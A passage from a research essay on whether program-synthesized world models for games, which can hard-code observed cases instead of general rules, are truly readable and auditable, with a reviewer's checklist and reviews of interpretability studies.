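OPINE-World's notes, which record why the agent adopted each rule, contain a similar case from g50t. The agent first thought that stepping on a plate opened a gate permanently. Nothing on levels 2 and 3 contradicted this, because the player had never pressed the plate twice without an action in between that reset the gate. On level 5, two presses six steps apart showed that each press switches the gate between two positions. A reviewer who noticed that this case was untested could have suggested trying a second press earlier.

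Notes like these also help a reviewer check a condition in the code. In dc22, clicks at steps 681 and 690 unexpectedly did nothing. The agent could have reproduced both results with a branch for each step number. Instead, it compared them with step 680, where a similar click had worked, and found that the game ignores a click that would move a bar out from under the player. In sc25, the agent noted that a reaction depends on a symbol's colour, not on the level.

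The notes come from the agent as a whole, so they don't show what the critic contributed. Courtis and colleagues tested OPINE-World without its statistics and without its lasting notes, and they compared different exploration methods and program structures. They never tested it without the critic, so we don't know whether the critic catches many special cases or very few.

Trelis tried to detect hard-coded programs with language models and failed, which is a reason for caution, although the attempt was brief and used older models. A critic also has more evidence if it can run the code on the recorded observations and request new ones.

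### A reviewer's list

A reviewer can combine these ideas into four checks. The first three find suspicious code, and the last shows how much that code contributes to the replay score.

1. Look for literals that occur in the data. A script can collect the coordinates, hashes and long constants in the code and search for them in the recorded states. On the grid, it would find all five cells in the patch list. Matches aren't proof of memorization. The movement table contains the pair (1, 0), for example, which would match if the player had ever stood in that cell. The closest test is Trelis's work on hard-coded grids, which concerned ARC puzzles and not dynamics code.

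2. Count the transitions that reach each branch. In the 16-step run, each branch of the patch list applies once, while the wall rule's branch applies five times. For a table, the reviewer has to count how often the program uses each entry, because the line that reads the table runs on every step. It is also better to count different states than steps, since three bumps at (4, 4) are hardly better evidence than one. A correct rule for a mechanic that has appeared only once will look suspicious too. None of the studies discussed so far reports such counts for dynamics code.

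3. Look for conditions on time or level. These include tests of the step, attempt or level number, and counters hidden in the state. Changing the number in a recorded state shows whether the prediction depends on it. Some of these conditions will be legitimate, and nobody has measured how well a search for them finds special cases.

4. Delete a branch or table entry and replay the record. Removing one branch from the patch list causes one wrong prediction, while removing the wall test causes five, in five different cells. The program should receive the recorded state before every step. Rodionov's verifier instead simulates each attempt from its beginning, so one deletion could make many later frames fail. If nothing fails, the branch may be unnecessary, or it may be a correct rule from prior knowledge, like the edge rule in Block. Of the four checks, this is the only one that researchers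 have used to measure memorized material in dynamics code, when Skoutnev and colleagues deleted the map strips from Twin's program for bp35.

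## What special cases do to the claim that the code is readable

Reviewers can look for memorized states only because a synthesized world model is code they can read. Researchers often give this as a reason to prefer code to other kinds of world model. Dainese and colleagues call code "precise, fast, reliable and interpretable", and Six and colleagues call code-based models "precise, auditable, and cheap to query". In their survey, Li and colleagues make the narrower claim that people can inspect, replay and verify the code independently of the language model that wrote it.

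The survey's claim is the easiest to defend because it is mainly about access. Anyone with the file can open and run it, whether it contains general rules or a list of cells. Calling the code interpretable suggests that a reader will also understand something by reading it, and special cases affect how much the reader understands.

### Safety arguments that depend on reading the model

Some proposals for making AI safe rely on a world model that people can check. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose systems with three parts: a world model, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that proves or estimates how reliably the AI meets the specification. They want the world model to be interpretable and open to audit because the proof holds only relative to that model, so people have to be able to trust it.

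Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked. A black-box simulator is at level 1, and a causal model that human experts have fully audited is at level 3. They suggest that language models could write world models as probabilistic programs, which might be "interpretable by default" if the language models learned from human-written code. Such programs could reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly someone audits them.

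The audit matters because a plan can be provably safe in a special-cased program and still fail in the real game. Suppose the player on the 10 by 10 grid stands at (2, 7), with a pit directly below and, on the right, a wall that the player has never touched. The plan is to press right and then down. In the patch list, the player moves to (3, 7) and then (3, 8), so a verifier can correctly prove that the plan avoids the pit in that program. In the real game, the wall stops the first move and the second drops the player into the pit.

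Dalrymple and colleagues allow for errors in the model. If it is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy proved safe for n steps is actually safe with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, that is about 37%. But using this bound requires a trustworthy value of ε for the states the policy will visit, and a perfect replay score doesn't provide one.

Later work has kept the emphasis on checkable models. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes world models with formal guarantees in its research agenda, and *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) calls for models that are "not only predictive but also formally analyzable". However, a formally analyzable model can still consist of memorized cases. The patch list is easy to analyze because software can run it on all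 400 state-action pairs, but the analysis would only describe the patch list, not the game.

### Four meanings of "readable"

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complains that papers often call models interpretable without saying what they mean, and argues that every such claim should specify a definition. For dynamics code, "readable" could mean at least four things:

- **Each line makes sense.** This is close to what Lipton calls decomposability, which requires an intuitive explanation for every input, parameter and calculation.
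- **A person can run the program in their head.** Lipton calls this simulatability. A person should be able to work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time.
- **The program contains the rules of the environment.**
- **A reader can use the program to predict what the environment will do in new states.**

Decomposability and simulatability depend on the program and its reader. The other two meanings also depend on the environment, so reading the source code is not enough to establish them.

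All three grid programs do well on the meanings that ignore the environment. The table describes the programs after the 16-step run, when 384 of the 400 pairs are still unrecorded. The last column applies to a reader who believes the program and traces it correctly.

| Program | Does each line make sense? | Work needed to trace one step | Does it contain the wall rule? | Correct predictions for unrecorded pairs |
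|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Yes | Search 16 entries | No | 55 of 384 |
| Patch list | Yes | Check five conditions, then add | No | 329 of 384 |
| Wall rule | Yes | Add, then search a map of 50 walls | Yes | 384 of 384 |

The lookup table gets 55 pairs right only because it predicts that nothing moves, which happens to be true of the 55 blocked moves the player hasn't tried. The patch list gets those 55 wrong. It is also a little easier to trace by hand than the wall rule, so it could score higher on a test of simulatability alone, even though it encodes less of the game.

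Lipton points out that simulatability can refer either to the size of the whole model or to the work needed for one prediction. A complete lookup table for the grid has 400 entries, which is a lot to read, but a single prediction uses only one. He also warns that "unwieldy rule lists" can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

Some special cases don't even make sense line by line, such as the hashes in Twin's program for bp35. A programmer can understand the instruction that looks up a hash, but can't learn anything from the hash about the frame it came from. Lipton's definition of decomposability excludes models whose inputs have no meaning to a person.

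A reader could still learn the rule from a long enough list of special cases. Someone who plotted all 60 exceptions on a grid would soon recognize the walls. But the reader would be doing the generalizing that the program didn't do.

### Tidy names and wrong summaries

The five branches of the patch list at least show the reader which cells they cover. If the synthesizer has moved them into the `BLOCKED` table from the section on simplification, a helpful name and a comment can make the program look more general still:

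```python
def hits_wall(state, action):
    """Return True if a wall blocks the player's move."""
    return (state["player"], action) in BLOCKED.get(state["level"], ())
```

The main function would then contain the line `if hits_wall(state, action): return state`. A reader who stops there will reasonably conclude that the program stops the player at every wall. If the player presses up at (4, 0), on the top edge, that reader expects the player to stay in place, but the program moves the player off the board.

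A plain-language summary can create the same false impression. If a language model summarizes this code as "The player moves one cell at a time and stops at walls," it describes the game correctly but not the program. Someone who checks the summary by playing the game will find it correct and may then trust the program more. They would discover the mismatch only by comparing the summary with the code or with the program's predictions in new states.

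This risk is plausible because the language model may have learned about walls from other games and can also treat the function's name as accurate. Lipton warns that after-the-fact explanations in general can be plausible and misleading. Rodionov's simplification prompts tell the agent to keep its description of the game consistent with its program, but the agent checks this itself. Nobody seems to have measured how often the comments or summaries of synthesized world models are wrong.

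People may also prefer a summary when the code would serve them better. In *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*, Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2021) asked 231 people to predict what a simulated car would do on a highway. Participants made four predictions after watching a video, then repeated them with an explanation of the car's policy, the rule it used to choose actions. Each person's explanation was either a decision tree, a program made of if-else statements, a text description, or a simplified version of the text.

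People got about 1.3 more of the four questions right with the tree than with the simplified text. The program also led to a larger improvement than the simplified text when the researchers weighted answers by confidence. Yet participants rated the simplified text as more useful than either the tree or the program. People with little computer science experience did predict better with the simplified text. The texts were accurate, so the study doesn't show what happens when a summary is wrong, but it does suggest that many people would choose to rely on the summary.

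### Checking a summary by rebuilding the program

One way to test a summary is to try to rebuild the code from it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest favouring theories that software can translate into natural language and back with little error. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis had already built a similar test in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (2023). One language model explains a program in words, and a second tries to rebuild the program from the explanation. A third checks that the explanation doesn't contain programming jargon. The score measures how similarly the original and rebuilt programs behave, using the best of five attempts.

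Bashir and colleagues tried this on 20 synthesized policies for MicroRTS, a strategy game. The rebuilt policies chose the same action as the originals about 94% of the time. When the researchers added 10 useless lines to each policy, agreement fell to 87%. With 23, it fell to 73%, no better than choosing another policy at random from the same set. Old patches that no longer do anything could similarly make dynamics code harder to explain, although the researchers wrote their useless lines specifically to obscure the code.

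This method could catch the false summary of the patch list. A model given the summary "stops at walls" would probably write the wall rule. The comparison would have to include states outside the record, where the wall rule and the patch list give different results.

The test measures whether a summary matches the code, not whether the code is general, so an accurate summary of the patch list would pass. Because Bashir and colleagues allow numbers in explanations, the first model could list the five blocked moves and the second could rebuild the list perfectly from that explanation.

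A high score doesn't guarantee that every sentence of the explanation is right. In one example from Bashir and colleagues, the explanation describes units as idle, but the program makes them attack enemies within range. The second model restored the attack instruction anyway. Bashir and colleagues also caution that a language model may know more about a game than the people reading the explanation, and they regard studies with human users as the gold standard.

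Misleading comments could affect the synthesizer as well as human readers. Courtis and colleagues tested OPINE-World without its lasting notes. In the game cd82, the full system scored 91.1, the version without them scored 7.9, and a version that kept code comments and docstrings scored 7.4. These scores come from a single game and don't measure whether the comments were accurate.

### The case for visible exceptions

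Defenders of code can reply that special cases are much less of a problem in a program than in a neural network, because anyone can see a branch for (4, 4), count it and delete it. By deleting the saved map strips, Skoutnev and colleagues showed exactly which of Twin's predictions depended on them. A memorized case in a network is usually spread over weights that also affect other predictions, so it is harder to find and to remove cleanly. Li and colleagues similarly describe world models stored in a network's parameters as accurate but hard to verify.

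Readers can also see how far an explicit exception applies. The condition `(x, y) == (4, 4)` shows that the program gives a result for one cell without explaining it, which is more useful than a false general rule. Some exceptions, such as a branch for a real trapdoor, are also correct.

Readers can see memorized special cases in source code, which is a strong argument for using code. This supports the claim that the code is auditable, but not the further claim that it explains the environment. The argument also depends on the exceptions staying visible. Moving them into a table behind a function called `hits_wall` makes the program tidier but the memorization harder to notice, so simplifying code to make it more readable can make it harder to audit.

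Readers may miss a special case even when it is written out in the code. In *How programmers read regular code*, Jbara and Feitelson used eye tracking to study functions that repeat the same basic pattern. They found that programmers put much more effort into the first repetitions than into later ones, which may explain why earlier work had found that such functions can be as easy to understand as shorter ones that do the same thing. A list of 60 similar branches is therefore less tiring to read than its length suggests. But if the 47th branch handles a trapdoor and all the others handle walls, a reader who has started to skim could easily miss it.

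Extra detail can also make errors harder to correct. A study quoted in the forum post *operationalizing interpretability* found that people were worse at correcting a model's inaccurate predictions when the model was transparent, apparently because the extra information overwhelmed them. The study didn't involve world-model code, so it is only a reason for caution.

### What studies of readers have found

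*Syntax, Predicates, Idioms* (It Will Never Work in Theory, 2021) summarizes an experiment on ordinary software in which 220 professional programmers interpreted short pieces of code with similar functions but different structures. `for` loops were significantly harder to understand than `if` statements, so replacing a general loop with a few special cases might make code easier to read line by line. Time and errors didn't always increase together. Loops that counted down took slightly longer to understand, while loops with unusual limits caused many more mistakes.

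The largest analysis, *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner, 2020), covers about 24,000 evaluations of 427 pieces of code from ten studies. It tested a metric that counts interruptions in the normal flow of code, giving more weight to nested ones. People took longer to understand code with higher scores and rated it as harder to understand. Results were mixed on whether they also understood it less accurately.

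Muñoz Barón and colleagues also describe an exam study that separates two of the meanings of "readable". Students in an introductory Java course traced some programs by hand and explained others in plain English. Cyclomatic complexity and nesting depth were significantly correlated with performance on the tracing questions, but not on the explanation questions. The programs were very short, so the result may not apply to larger ones, but it fits the grid example, where a program can be easy to trace and still contain no rule to explain.

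Feitelson argues in *From Code Complexity Metrics to Program Comprehension* that how a particular developer perceives code may matter more than the code's own characteristics. A reader who has played the game would notice a missing wall rule much sooner than one who hasn't.

Studies of programmatic policies, which choose actions instead of predicting their effects, come closer to world models, but many rely on opinions or indirect measures. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a survey in which 19 AI experts chose the most interpretable of four types of policy. The instructions said they didn't have to read the policies carefully. A survey like that measures how readable a policy looks, which tidy names can improve.

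Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, measure readability without human readers. They estimate how hard a policy is to trace from the time a computer needs for one decision, and how hard it is to read in full from its size in bytes. First they "unfold" each policy into basic operations, because a call such as `policy.predict(s)` looks equally simple whatever computation it performs. Without this step, policies of very different sizes got almost the same scores. Unfolding `hits_wall` would likewise expose its table. But the measures would still rate a short list of exceptions as more readable than a longer program with the correct rules.

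Other researchers have tested whether people can predict a policy's decisions. *ReShap* (2026) describes a study in which 50 people used a decision tree to work out its next action in the video game Ms. Pac-Man. The researchers recorded accuracy, response time and trust separately, so the study could detect people who trusted a model they couldn't follow.

These tests don't transfer directly to world models. A policy chooses the agent's actions, so someone who predicts its output correctly knows what the agent will do. But a world model can be wrong about the world, and predicting its output correctly doesn't reveal the error. For example, a person could trace the patch list correctly for all 55 untried blocked moves and give the wrong answer about the game every time.

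There seems to be no published test of how well people understand synthesized world-model code. *Code Plans, Diffusion Renders* (2026) includes a user study of a world model based partly on code, but the participants rated videos and didn't read the program.

Coding agents have been better tested as readers. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) defines a readable world model as one that coding agents can examine and reason about. In its experiments, OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, read the source code of various environments and wrote policies that matched or outperformed those from conventional reinforcement learning, with far less experience of the environment. However, this was each environment's real source code, which contains the true rules by definition. Repeating the experiment with synthesized code would show how much special cases mislead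 an agent that reads them.

### What a readability claim should report

To defend a claim that the code is readable, researchers would first need to say what they mean by "readable" and who the readers are. If they mean that the code is auditable, they could, without recruiting anyone, report the size of the whole program, including its data tables, and the number of replayed transitions that fail when they delete its special cases.

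A claim that the code helps people understand the environment needs to be tested on readers. The researchers could show people the program, ask what will happen in states outside the record, and compare each answer with the program and the real environment. For example, if the player presses up at (4, 0), the patch list moves the player off the board, but in the game nothing happens. Someone who answers "nothing happens" is right about the game but has misunderstood the program.

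Many people would give that answer without seeing any code, because they expect the edge of a board to stop a player. The test therefore needs a comparison group without the program, or a round of predictions before people see it, as in Tambwekar and colleagues' study. It should also include mechanics that people can't guess from other games.

Asking readers how a change affects the program's predictions would be especially useful for finding special cases. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) measured decomposability by asking people how a formula behaves when one of its variables changes. For the grid, the equivalent question is what the program will predict if someone moves the wall next to (4, 4). With the patch list, the prediction stays the same, but a reader who believed the name `hits_wall` would expect it to change.

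If the researchers publish a plain-language summary with the code, they should test it in the same way. One group could make predictions from the summary and another from the program. If people who read the summary predict the game correctly but the program incorrectly, the summary may be a good guide to the rules, but it is a poor basis for trusting a plan the program produced.
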